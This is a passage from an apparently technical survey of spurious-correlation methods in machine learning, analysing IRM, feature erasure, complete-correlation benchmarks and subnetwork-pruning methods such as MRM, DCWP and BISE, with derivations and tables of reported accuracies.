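If a model uses a single two-valued feature that matches the label with probability p, the derivative is zero when the score is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In the coloured digits of Lin and colleagues, colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so the log odds are 1.39 and 2.20. No single score makes the derivative zero in both environments, so the model incurs a penalty for using colour. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, so a score of 1.10 makes the derivative zero in both, and the model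 can use shape without a penalty.

Now suppose that colour matches every label in both environments. With a score of c, the derivative is −cσ(−c), where σ is the logistic function. Its size is 0.03 at c = 5 and 0.0005 at c = 10, so the penalty vanishes in both environments as c grows. The relation between colour and label is the same in both environments, which is the property IRM is designed to find. Since shape still leaves an average loss of at least 0.56 and colour can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, IRM would select colour over shape.

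If shape also matched every label, using either feature would give zero loss and zero penalty, and the outcome would again depend on which one the network learned faster. The penalty would return only if the spurious correlation were weaker in some environment, which would mean that environment contained counterexamples.

### Erasing the spurious feature

Another approach is to specify the spurious feature and remove it from the representation. A typical method trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the background from the representation, and trains the main network to make those predictions fail. If the main network succeeds completely, the representation h is independent of the spurious feature s. When λ = 0, the background identifies the label, so h also contains no information about the label, and the classifier can do no better than guess.

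The cost is high even under partial correlation. Suppose that half of the images show waterbirds and half have water in the background, and that the classifier can see both perfectly but has to answer "waterbird" for the same fraction c of images on each background. (Independence requires this.) On water, a share 1 − λ of the birds are waterbirds. The best strategy is to give all the "waterbird" answers to real waterbirds, which gets c of them right as well as the λ landbirds. On land, the same reasoning gives 1 − c + λ correct answers. The average of the two is

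½ + λ,

provided that c lies between λ and 1 − λ. With 5% counterexamples, complete independence limits training accuracy to 55%, and with none it limits it to 50%.

Nam and colleagues tested a method of roughly this kind, HEX, which uses a hand-built module to extract texture from an image and then tries to remove that texture from the representation. They used small photographs in which each kind of object usually came with one kind of image corruption. With 5% counterexamples, HEX scored 21.7% on balanced images and ordinary training scored 45.2%. This fits the calculation, though HEX may also have done badly because its texture module was poorly suited to these corruptions.

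The usual way to avoid this problem is to require independence within each class. Among waterbirds, for example, the representation should contain no information about whether the background is land or water. This works as intended when there are counterexamples, because the bird rule treats all waterbirds alike and so satisfies the requirement, while the background rule violates it.

Under complete correlation, every waterbird is on water, so the background s is constant within the class y. Every representation h is therefore independent of the background given the class, even one that records only the background. Formally, H(s | y) = 0 implies I(h; s | y) = 0. The adversary could predict the background correctly from the class alone.

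Partial erasure can still work, as it did when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues subtracted the patterns from "unlearnable" photographs. The erasure was partial because the rest of each photograph still predicted the label, and therefore the pattern. But someone has to know or guess where in the input the spurious feature lies.

### The complete-correlation benchmarks

Lee and colleagues tested ERM, JTT and group DRO on datasets without counterexamples. To make these datasets, they kept only the majority groups in the training sets of three standard benchmarks and left the target data unchanged.

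Waterbirds-CC (for "complete correlation") is Waterbirds without the 240 counterexamples. CelebA-CC uses four pairs of facial attributes, with one of each pair as the label and the other as the spurious feature, and leaves out the two minority groups. None of these is the usual pair of blond hair and gender, so the scores aren't comparable with those on standard CelebA.

MultiNLI-CC comes from a collection of 206,175 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" and "nothing" are more common in contradictions. Negation is either present or absent, so it can't distinguish all three labels by itself, even in training. At most it can separate contradictions from the other two labels, so the correlation in MultiNLI-CC is less complete than the name suggests.

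The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Task | Label and spurious feature | Guessing | ERM | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Bird; background | 50.0% | 7.0% (60.5%) | 26.5% (44.6%) | 47.1% (55.6%) |
| CelebA-CC-1 | Mouth slightly open; lipstick | 50.0% | 57.0% (70.9%) | 51.2% (71.4%) | 59.3% (71.6%) |
| CelebA-CC-2 | Attractive; smiling | 50.0% | 41.1% (73.1%) | 59.8% (78.7%) | 61.3% (71.6%) |
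| MultiNLI-CC | Relation between sentences; negation | 33.3% | 22.8% (53.2%) | 40.5% (80.0%) | 39.8% (79.1%) |

Lee and colleagues expected JTT and group DRO to fail. They call the comparison naive, since both methods need minority examples to upweight and neither uses the unlabelled target data that their own method, DivDis, relies on. The results show how JTT and group DRO perform outside the conditions they were designed for, and aren't evidence against using them when the spurious correlation is only partial.

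On Waterbirds-CC all three methods did worse than guessing on their worst group. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 47.1%, compared with 7.0% for ERM, but its average accuracy of 55.6% suggests that the improvement didn't come from learning about birds. Landbirds on land make up 2,255 of the 5,794 test images. If every group scores at least 47.1% and the average over all test images is 55.6%, accuracy on landbirds on land can be at most 69%. The same calculation for JTT gives at most 73%.

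Aligned images are the most common kind in the training set, and a model that followed the background would get nearly all of them right. Both methods seem to have improved accuracy on their worst group partly by getting worse at the aligned images and moving closer to guessing. For group DRO, strong regularisation might be the reason.

The ERM score also depends heavily on training details. Kirichenko and colleagues found 38.4% worst-group accuracy for a network trained on Waterbirds without counterexamples, compared with 7.0% here. Lee and colleagues reported 34.8% for an ensemble of two ordinarily trained models in another comparison on Waterbirds-CC. Differences of 20 or 30 points between methods are hard to interpret when different versions of ordinary training differ by as much.

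The results for CelebA and MultiNLI are better, and most are above chance, but they don't show that JTT or group DRO found a way to identify the true feature. On CelebA-CC-1, ERM alone scored 57.0%, and JTT did slightly worse.

The choice of attributes seems to matter more than the choice of method. When the label was wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones, ERM scored 71.9% and group DRO 83.7%. When the label was heavy makeup and the spurious feature was big lips, they scored 23.0% and 21.7%. A plausible explanation is that wavy hair is easier for a network to pick up than high cheekbones, so it learns much of the right feature whichever method trains it. (A second table in the paper gives lower figures for JTT on the first two CelebA tasks, apparently because its entries slipped by one column.)

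Lee and colleagues also used the paired digits and photographs from the simplicity bias experiments, with every 0 next to a car and every 1 next to a truck. None of the three methods scored above 50% on target images that covered all four combinations of digit and vehicle.

### Choosing the settings

The methods have settings to choose, such as how long JTT trains its first network and how much weight it gives to the error set. Researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. This requires validation examples from every group, labeled by group.

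Lee and colleagues show how much this matters by reproducing figures from the paper that introduced JTT. The figures compare models chosen by worst-group accuracy with models chosen by average accuracy, on the standard versions of both datasets. CVaR DRO, a relative of group DRO that needs no group labels, minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
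|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

All the figures are worst-group accuracies on test data. JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, and Learning from Failure lost even more. Li and colleagues list 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM on the same two datasets, so with the wrong selection rule all three methods did worse than having no debiasing method at all. (The ERM figures may have benefited from worst-group selection too, in which case the comparison is somewhat unfair.)

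JTT is sensitive to when the first network stops training. If it stops too early, the error set contains many aligned examples that the network hasn't learned yet. If it stops too late, the network has memorised the counterexamples and the error set is nearly empty. Average accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop, because a setting that helps a rare group often lowers accuracy slightly on the common ones.

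The validation sets behind the "average" columns still contained counterexamples, which contributed at least a little to the average. A validation set split from perfectly correlated training data has none. Choosing a model by worst-group accuracy doesn't help in that case either, because the measure includes only the two groups in that data.

The standard Waterbirds validation set would avoid this problem, but it has more than twice as many counterexamples as the original training set. Someone who has those counterexamples might do better to train on some of them, as Kirichenko and colleagues do.

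## What happens to methods that select a subnetwork?

Some methods change the network instead of reweighting the training examples. Suppose a network classifies animals mainly by their background, but some of its weights respond to the animal. Switching off the weights that respond to the background would leave a subnetwork that classifies by the animal. A mask, which is a list of zeros and ones, specifies which weights stay on.

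Some trained networks probably contain a subnetwork for the true feature, since the small network in the XOR model split into one part for the true feature and another for the spurious one. But a method still has to find the mask that selects this subnetwork. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ masks, and many of them may fit the training labels equally well.

### How mask learning works

The usual procedure starts with a trained network and freezes its weights w. Each weight wᵢ gets a new adjustable number θᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

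πᵢ = σ(θᵢ), where σ is the logistic function.

At each step, the procedure draws a random mask m using these probabilities, runs the network with the weights mᵢwᵢ, and adjusts the θᵢ to lower

L(m ⊙ w) + α Σ θᵢ.

L is the average loss on the labelled examples, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. The second term, a sparsity penalty of strength α, pushes every θᵢ down, so a weight remains only if removing it would raise the loss. At the end, the procedure keeps the weights whose πᵢ is above one half and sets the others to zero.

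Gradient descent can't directly learn a mask of zeros and ones, because a tiny change in θᵢ almost never changes the mask. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) describes the standard solution, in which the network predicts with the hard mask but the gradients come from a smooth approximation to it.

### Modular Risk Minimisation

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, applied mask learning to spurious features. They built FullColoredMNIST, a dataset that pairs each of the ten handwritten digits with its own colour. The training images come from two environments. In one, every digit has its usual colour. In the other, 90% do and the rest have random colours. All the test images have random colours.

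If the two environments are the same size, 5% of the training images have random colours. About one in ten of these get the usual colour by chance, so roughly 4.5% of the training images are counterexamples. An ordinarily trained network scored 57.8% on the test images, compared with 99.0% for a network trained on randomly coloured digits.

Zhang and colleagues first looked for the best mask they could get using data from the target distribution, which a normal application wouldn't have. They call this an oracle mask. They split the randomly coloured images in two, learned a mask for the biased network on one part, and tested the masked network on the other. It recognised digits much better than the whole network did.

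Zhang and colleagues then reset the surviving weights to their values before training and trained this subnetwork on the biased images. The subnetwork again did much better than the full network on randomly coloured digits. Random subnetworks of the same size stayed below 60%, so having fewer weights wasn't enough. They call this the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, after an earlier finding that large networks contain small subnetworks that can be trained alone without losing accuracy.

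They acknowledge that comparing the oracle with ordinary training is unfair. Their practical method, Modular Risk Minimisation (MRM), therefore uses only the training set. It trains the full network by ERM, learns a mask with the sparsity penalty, then resets the surviving weights and retrains them. The other two datasets in the table show objects on plain coloured backgrounds (ColoredObject) or in front of scenery (SceneObject).

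| Dataset | Share of images with the usual pairing, by environment | ERM | MRM | Training without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullColoredMNIST | 100% and 90% | 57.8% | 73.0% | 99.0% |
| ColoredObject | 80% and 60% | 43.7% | 54.9% | 72.4% |
| SceneObject | 90% and 70% | 37.3% | 39.4% | 56.5% |

The gains on the first two datasets are substantial, but the gain on SceneObject is smaller than the spread between ERM runs. On ColoredObject, MRM also raised training accuracy from 87.6% to 94.0%, so part of the improvement may just come from better training. MRM can also be combined with other methods, and on FullColoredMNIST it raised the accuracy of group DRO from 78.3% to 85.5%.

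Zhang and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a method with no information about colour could favour digits over colours. In the model, the true feature is a single number that always matches the label, while the spurious feature consists of many numbers that each match the label less reliably. An accurate rule needs only one weight if it uses the true feature but many if it uses the spurious one, so a preference for sparse networks favours the true feature.

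### An example with four features

This explanation depends on the spurious features predicting the label imperfectly, as a small example shows. Suppose there is one true feature and three spurious ones, each equal to +1 or −1. The network gives each feature a weight of 1, adds up the features that the mask keeps, and predicts the sign of the total. If the total is zero, it guesses, which counts as half an error.

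Fifteen masks keep at least one weight. The table gives their error rates in three cases: when every spurious feature always matches the label, when each matches it 95% of the time independently of the others, and when the spurious features are random, as they might be in the target distribution.

| Weights kept | Number of masks | Training error, complete correlation | Training error, 95% correlation | Error with random spurious features |
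|---|---|---|---|---|
| True only | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| True and one spurious | 3 | 0% | 2.5% | 25% |
| True and two spurious | 3 | 0% | 0.25% | 25% |
| All four | 1 | 0% | 0.37% | 31.25% |
| One spurious | 3 | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| Two spurious | 3 | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| Three spurious | 1 | 0% | 0.73% | 50% |

At 95% correlation, the mask that keeps only the true feature has the lowest training error and the fewest weights. Pruning the full network to this mask would reduce its error on the target from 31.25% to zero.

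Under complete correlation, every mask in the table has zero training error. The sparsity penalty eliminates all masks with two or more weights but leaves four single-weight masks, three of which keep a spurious feature. If the procedure picked one of the four at random, the expected error on the target would be 37.5%. This is higher than the full network's error, because the full network keeps the true feature, which sometimes outweighs the spurious ones.

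In practice, mask learning minimises a loss that also depends on confidence, so it can select the wrong mask when two are equally sparse and accurate. In the earlier linear model with inputs (3y, y) and weights (1.5, 0.5), keeping only the spurious weight gives a margin of 4.5 and a logistic loss of 0.011. Keeping only the true weight gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. Both masks keep one weight and classify every training example correctly, but mask learning will select the spurious one because its loss is lower.

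### Bounds on the error of a pruned network

*Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) analyses a more general version of this example. The data has one true feature, which always matches the label, and D spurious features, each of which matches the label independently with probability p. A linear classifier is first trained in the ordinary way, and rᵢ is the ratio of its weight on spurious feature i to its weight on the true feature. The mask then keeps the true feature's weight with probability π₀ and the weight on spurious feature i with probability πᵢ.

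Their first theorem gives an upper bound on the training error,

2 exp( −2 [π₀ + (2p − 1) Σ rᵢπᵢ]² / (1 + 4 Σ rᵢ²) ),

and one on the target error when the spurious features are random,

2 exp( −2π₀² / (1 + 4 Σ rᵢ²) ).

Both bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent bounded quantities can fall far from its average. Keeping a spurious weight lowers the training bound, since (2p − 1)rᵢπᵢ is positive, but has no effect on the target bound. Park and colleagues conclude that a gap between the two bounds is unavoidable and that the spurious weights therefore tend to survive pruning.

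The conclusion about spurious weights is plausible, but the theorem compares upper bounds on the errors, and the bounds can differ even when the errors don't. Suppose the mask keeps the true feature and one spurious feature with half its weight. The true feature then always outweighs the spurious one, so the training and target errors are both zero. But with p = 1, the training bound is 21% and the target bound is 74%.

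The bounds are also very loose in the four-feature example. With equal weights and complete correlation they come to:

| Weights kept | Training error | Training bound | Target error | Target bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True only | 0% | 171% | 0% | 171% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 31.25% | 171% |
| Three spurious | 0% | 50% | 50% | 200% |

An upper bound above 100% does not restrict an error rate. The target bound is the same for the perfect mask and the full network, so it can't be used to choose between them. The table of actual errors is better evidence that complete correlation is a problem for pruning.

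The second theorem adds counterexamples. With probability φ, each spurious feature is set to the opposite of the label, and otherwise it matches the label with probability p as before. The factor 2p − 1 in the training bound then becomes

2p(1 − φ) − 1,

which falls to zero at φ = 1 − 1/(2p). The training and target bounds are then equal, because the spurious features have become random. At p = 0.95 this takes a φ of about 0.47, and at p = 1 it takes exactly one half. Someone with a few counterexamples could approximate this mixture by showing them to the network more often. With none, the theorem describes data that would help but offers no way to get it.

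Park and colleagues also study how the weight ratio changes during training. When p is below 1, each spurious weight levels off at ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 at p = 0.95, while the true weight keeps growing. The ratio therefore tends to zero, though very slowly when p is close to 1. When p = 1, all the features get the same gradient, so their weights keep growing together and the ratio tends to 1. In a simulation with 15 spurious features, the average ratio rose towards 1 as p went from 0.6 to 0.99. Training under complete correlation would therefore produce roughly the equal weights used in the four-feature example, provided the features have the same scale.

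### Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning

Since the theory suggests that training on more counterexamples helps, Park and colleagues built a method to find them, called Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP). It first trains a deliberately biased network with the loss used in Learning from Failure. It then uses the network's misclassified training examples as counterexamples, as JTT does.

DCWP then trains the main network by ERM, freezes its weights and learns a mask over them. The loss for the mask gives extra weight to the examples that DCWP identified as counterexamples. A second, contrastive loss pulls their representations towards those of other examples in the same class, so a cow on sand ends up closer to the cows on grass. After pruning, DCWP fine-tunes the remaining weights with the same losses, starting from their trained values.

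The following accuracies are for models trained on data in which 99.5% of examples were aligned. The first two rows give accuracy on balanced test data, and the BFFHQ row gives accuracy on counterexamples.

| Dataset | ERM | MRM | Learning from Failure | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.4% | 61.0% | 83.7% | 93.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (each class usually has one type of image corruption) | 22.0% | 23.9% | 27.0% | 35.9% |
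| BFFHQ (young and old faces) | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 60.4% |

DCWP did best on all three datasets, by a wide margin on the first two. MRM, which learns its mask with the ordinary loss, made little difference. On coloured digits it was no better than ERM even with 5% counterexamples, where both scored 95.2%. This seems to conflict with the 15-point gain Zhang and colleagues found on their own coloured digits. But the two experiments used different networks, training and datasets, and ordinary training left much more room for improvement in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

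To find out where DCWP's advantage comes from, Park and colleagues switched its parts on and off. They used coloured digits with 1% counterexamples and an optimiser that gave lower scores overall:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 43.1% |
| Extra weight on suspected counterexamples, no pruning | 73.2% |
| Extra weight and contrastive loss, no pruning | 79.3% |
| Extra weight and pruning | 84.8% |
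| Extra weight, contrastive loss and pruning | 88.0% |

Without any pruning, the network gained 36 points from better use of the suspected counterexamples. Pruning added another 9, so the mask seems to help, but less than the counterexamples do.

The search for counterexamples doesn't have to be very accurate. On BFFHQ, only 31% of the examples it selected were real counterexamples, and it found 31% of the counterexamples in the training set. DCWP still improved on ERM by 8 points. But when there are no counterexamples to find, DCWP has the same problem as JTT, and if the selected set is empty, Park and colleagues' loss, as written, divides by zero.

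### Masks over whole filters

A newer method, Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), removes whole neurons or filters. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues chose this structured pruning in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) partly because it speeds up the network without special hardware. Each filter has one mask parameter, which determines whether the network multiplies the filter's output by zero or one. The original weights stay frozen unless the subnetwork is fine-tuned afterwards.

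BISE needs a label for the spurious feature on each training image. It attaches an auxiliary classifier to the network's representation and trains it to predict the spurious feature. Meanwhile, it adjusts the masks to lower

L_w + γ I(b̂; b).

L_w is a weighted classification loss, and I(b̂; b) is the mutual information between the auxiliary classifier's prediction b̂ and the spurious feature b, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second term therefore favours masks that make the spurious feature hard to predict from the representation.

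Both terms depend on counterexamples. If there are C classes, C values of the spurious feature and an aligned share of ρ, the weights in L_w are

1/(Cρ) for an aligned example and (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)) for a counterexample.

With ten classes and ρ = 0.995, an aligned example has a weight of about 0.1 and a counterexample has a weight of 180. The counterexamples make up 0.5% of the data but 90% of the total weight. This is the right proportion because, in balanced data with ten colours, nine images in ten would have a colour that doesn't match their class. At ρ = 1, the formula for a counterexample's weight divides by zero. A program could skip this calculation because there would be no counterexamples, but every example would then have the same weight of 1/C, and L_w would be a rescaled version of the ordinary loss.

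De Moura Matos and colleagues compute the information term only on counterexamples because they don't want to penalise a classifier for being accurate. When the label and the spurious feature nearly always go together, an accurate classifier's predictions necessarily carry information about the spurious feature. Under complete correlation, there are no counterexamples on which to compute the term. Computing it on the aligned examples instead would penalise the network for encoding the label, as happened with erasure.

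The table gives accuracy on balanced test images. In BiasedMNIST, the spurious feature is the background colour of a handwritten digit. The selected mask is the best one found during training, chosen using a balanced validation set, while the final mask needs no such data. Blank cells mean that no result was listed.

| Dataset | Aligned share ρ | Whole network | BISE, final mask | BISE, selected mask | BISE, fine-tuned |
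|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMNIST | 99% | 88.9% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| BiasedMNIST | 99.5% | 75.1% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 96.3% |
| BiasedMNIST | 99.7% | 66.1% | 88.3% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | | 57.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% | | 50.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | | 42.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | | 34.2% |

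On BiasedMNIST, with only 0.3% counterexamples, removing filters raised accuracy by 22 points without changing any of the remaining weights. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, removing filters alone no longer improved accuracy once 99% of the images were aligned. Fine-tuning still helped, but it retrains the weights with the loss that emphasises counterexamples, so this improvement isn't evidence that the original network already contained a good subnetwork.

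An ablation on BiasedMNIST at 99% again suggests that the method relies on the counterexamples. Mask learning with the ordinary loss scored 91.9%, three points above the whole network. Adding the weights raised this to 96.0%, and adding the information term as well raised it to 96.1%. The information term mainly made the subnetwork smaller. The three-point gain with the ordinary loss may come partly from the validation set.

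Validation data mattered more for CivilComments, the dataset of toxic online comments. Worst-group accuracy was 59.6% for the whole network, 67.9% for the final mask and 80.4% for the mask selected on validation data. More than half of the improvement therefore came from using validation data to choose the mask.

BISE can also work without labels for the spurious feature. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a second network on CelebA for a single pass and used its predictions as substitute labels, so images it misclassified counted as counterexamples. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 85.1% with the final mask. Under complete correlation, these substitute labels would fail for the same reason as JTT's error set.

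### What other methods need from the data

Spurious Feature-targeted Pruning (SFP; Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an example with an unusually low loss is dominated by spurious features. It identifies the directions in the network's representation that the network uses most for these examples, then weakens and prunes the parts of the network that depend on those directions.

Wang and colleagues assume that the training set contains a large share p_i of examples with the spurious feature and a small share p_o without it. Their threshold for a "low" loss is approximately

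average loss − p_o(p_i − p_o)(1 − s),

where s measures how much the features of the two kinds of example overlap. If p_o is zero, the threshold is simply the average loss. The method would then treat every example with a below-average loss as dominated by spurious features, including a particularly clear picture of a cow on grass. Pruning the directions that this picture uses could remove the grass, the cow or both. This might help if the spurious feature is much easier than the true one, but then the method is relying on a guess about difficulty.

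(Wang and colleagues criticise earlier subnetwork methods for needing full access to target data, and Park and colleagues make a similar complaint about needing known counterexamples. This is true of the oracle mask of Zhang and colleagues, but MRM itself uses only the training set.)

PRUSC, a method by Le and colleagues, clusters the training examples by their representations in the last hidden layer instead of using the network's mistakes, since a network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes too few of them. It then learns a mask with a contrastive loss that breaks up these clusters and draws examples of the same class together. It doesn't need group labels, even in the validation set.

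Le and colleagues expect images with the same spurious feature to lie close together. In a network trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, for example, the images of people without blond hair separated into groups that roughly matched age and whether the person had a beard. They report that PRUSC had the best worst-group accuracy among methods without group labels on CelebA, Waterbirds and a skin cancer dataset.

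PRUSC doesn't require the model to make mistakes, but it requires the spurious feature to vary within a class. If all the cows are on grass, the clusters within the "cow" class must reflect something else, such as the animal's pose or the weather. Drawing these clusters together would make the network less sensitive to pose or weather but would not stop it from using the grass.

Le and colleagues also suggest that a smaller network may depend less on an easy feature. They trained a network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, where horizontal position alone nearly determined the class. The full network learned a nearly straight boundary. When they removed a random half of its weights in both training and testing, the boundary curved, so it also depended on vertical position. But random subnetworks did no better than the full network on FullColoredMNIST, so the effect doesn't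 seem reliable.

The main requirements of the six approaches are:

| Approach | Information used to choose the mask | Under complete correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle mask | Labelled data with random spurious features | Still works, because the extra data contain counterexamples |
| MRM | Training labels | Masks for the true and spurious features can tie |
| DCWP | Training labels and the mistakes of a biased network | Every mistake is on an aligned example |
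| BISE | Training labels and real or substitute labels for the spurious feature | The counterexample weight is undefined and the information term has no examples |
| SFP | Training labels and the assumption that easy examples are spurious | The loss threshold separates easy aligned examples from hard ones |
| PRUSC | Training labels and clusters of representations | The clusters within a class can't separate values of the spurious feature |

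The entries in the last column follow from how the methods work. In the main results of Zhang et al., Park et al. and De Moura Matos et al., every training set contains counterexamples, and the smallest share is 0.3%.

### Did the subnetwork exist before the search?

Anyone using these methods has to assume that the biased network contains a good subnetwork, and De Moura Matos and colleagues say that BISE can't be expected to work otherwise. The oracle mask result seems to be the best evidence for this assumption, because the masked network recognised digits well using only the frozen weights of a biased network, but it isn't conclusive. Learning a mask is itself a kind of training, so a mask learned on balanced data may create an ability that the network didn't have.

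Suppose an untrained network has four hidden units. Two of them respond to the animal and have random output weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and the other two respond to the background and have output weights of 0.3 and −0.9. The network's score is

0.3 × animal − 0.6 × background,

so it follows the background, and gets even that backwards on the training photographs. If a mask keeps only the first unit, the score becomes 0.8 × animal and the network classifies every animal correctly. No weight has changed and the network never learned anything about animals. With ten units that respond to the animal, the chance that at least one has a positive output weight is 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or 99.9%.

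Real networks offer far more choices. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to untrained image networks and reached 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2020) reports a subnetwork of a large random network that was as accurate on ImageNet as a trained ResNet-34.

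An oracle mask that recognises digits is therefore weak evidence that the biased network had learned to recognise digits. A better test would repeat the same search, with the same balanced data, on an untrained copy of the network. Only the difference in accuracy between the two could be credited to the biased training. The random subnetworks that Zhang and colleagues tested show that a random mask isn't enough, but they don't show how well a learned mask can do with random weights.

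This may also affect the functional lottery ticket hypothesis. Zhou, Lan and colleagues derived some of their masks from the weights of trained networks and then applied them to the same networks' initial weights. Zhang and colleagues did much the same with the oracle mask before retraining, so the oracle subnetwork might have been able to recognise some digits before it was trained on any biased images. They found that its advantage disappeared when they gave it new random weights. This would be expected if the mask worked by selecting useful weights from the original random ones, but it is also consistent with their view that a good subnetwork needs its original starting point.

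This objection applies less to BISE, because BISE makes one choice per filter instead of one per weight and learns its masks from the biased training set. In De Moura Matos and colleagues' tests, removing filters at random quickly reduced accuracy, and removing those with the smallest weights never improved on the whole network. But these comparisons also used trained filters. For CelebA and Corrupted CIFAR-10, the network started from ImageNet weights, so a good subnetwork could have come from pretraining.

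Kirichenko and colleagues' control for linear probes was a network trained only on the spurious half of each image. The same control would be useful for methods that select a subnetwork. Searching for a mask in such a network would show how much general-purpose filters can do without any training on the true feature.

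## How many counterexamples are enough?

Many of the experiments described so far used training sets in which 99.5% of the examples were aligned. In principle, this differs in kind from 100%, because one photograph of a cow on sand, with a label we can trust, disproves the background rule no matter how many cows on grass fit it. If labels are less reliable, a few more photographs are enough. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and we have five counterexamples. There is a 99.1% chance that most of the five labels agree with the animal rule, so choosing the rule that matches the majority would almost always be right.

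A network doesn't choose between rules like this. It minimises average loss, and a rule that uses only the spurious feature can have a very low average loss when counterexamples are rare. The lowest it can reach is

−λ log λ − (1 − λ) log(1 − λ),

which is 0.33 at λ = 0.1, 0.031 at λ = 0.005 and zero at λ = 0. With 0.5% counterexamples, learning to recognise the animal can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.031.

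Early in training, there is hardly any difference between 99.5% and 100%. Fazla and Hashemi prove, for a simplified model of network training, that the spurious feature develops faster at first when

β_s (1 − 2λ) > β_c,

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and true features. Going from λ = 0.005 to λ = 0 changes the left-hand side by 1%. If the spurious feature is twice as strong as the true one, λ has to reach 25% before the true feature can develop as fast.

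### The source and the sample

A training set may contain no counterexamples even if the distribution it was drawn from does. If a fraction λ of the distribution consists of counterexamples, the chance that n independent examples include none is (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 37%.

One counterexample may not be enough either. A model that has seen a cow on sand could still learn to predict "camel" only for a camel on sand, so we also need a camel on grass. In the table, we assume that λ = 0.001 and that the two kinds of counterexample are equally common.

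| Training examples | Chance of no counterexamples | Chance that at least one kind is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 84.5% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% | 1.3% |

If a fraction λ of examples are counterexamples, a dataset needs about 3/λ examples to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. If somebody checks 1,000 examples and finds no counterexample, λ could still be as high as 0.3%, so more data from the same source would probably help. It would not help in the X-ray datasets, because each source supplied only one label.

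The same calculation applies to validation data. If somebody sets aside 1,000 of 10,000 examples at random, the remaining 9,000 will contain about nine counterexamples on average, but the validation set has a 37% chance of containing none.

### Memorised counterexamples

A network can also classify its training counterexamples correctly without learning the true feature, by memorising them. In the linear example, aligned inputs are (3y, y) and counterexamples are (−3y, y), with the spurious feature first. Suppose each example also has its own pattern, such as the exact arrangement of grass in one photograph, and that these patterns are at right angles to one another, each with squared length R². The model can then correct its error on a counterexample by putting weight on that example's pattern.

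With enough training, gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. If there are very many aligned examples, memorising them all would be wasteful, so the two features have to supply their margin:

3w₁ + w₂ = 1.

On a counterexample, the features supply −3w₁ + w₂, which equals 1 − 6w₁, so its pattern has to supply the missing 6w₁. This adds 36w₁²/R² to the squared length of the weights. With k counterexamples, the shortest vector has

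w₁ = 3 / (10 + 36k/R²).

The pattern of a new counterexample is unfamiliar and contributes nothing, so its margin is 1 − 6w₁. This is positive only if

k > 2R²/9.

With R² = 100, the model needs 23 counterexamples. With ten, it classifies all ten correctly but has a margin of −0.32 on new ones. With fifty, that margin rises to +0.36.

In this model, adding aligned examples doesn't change the number of counterexamples needed to stop reliance on the spurious feature. That number rises with R², so a model that can easily tell individual images apart needs more counterexamples. Real networks are more complicated, and people often stop training long before the weights settle. But this kind of memorisation would explain how the ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues could classify all 56 waterbirds on land correctly in training and still do badly on new ones.

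Even a large number of counterexamples can be too few if their share, λ, is very small. The XOR theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar applies when λ is much smaller than 1/log d, where d is the number of dimensions. Each batch contains more than d examples, so if λ = 1/√d, which meets this condition, it contains more than √d counterexamples on average. As d grows, the network is trained on more counterexamples, yet its accuracy on them tends to zero. It can't be memorising them, because every batch is new. However, the theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, and the network takes longer to learn the true feature as λ falls.

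### Number and share in real images

Fazla and Hashemi also trained networks on a tenth of each dataset, which helps separate the effect of the number of counterexamples from the effect of their share. A random tenth has about the same share of counterexamples as the full training set but only a tenth as many. A tenth balanced by group has a much higher share but no more counterexamples than the full set. The figures are worst-group accuracies for ordinary training with balanced classes.

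| Training images | Waterbirds (5% counterexamples in the full set) | Coloured digits (0.5% in the full set) |
|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 81.2% | 56.6% |
| Random tenth | 62.2% | 1.8% |
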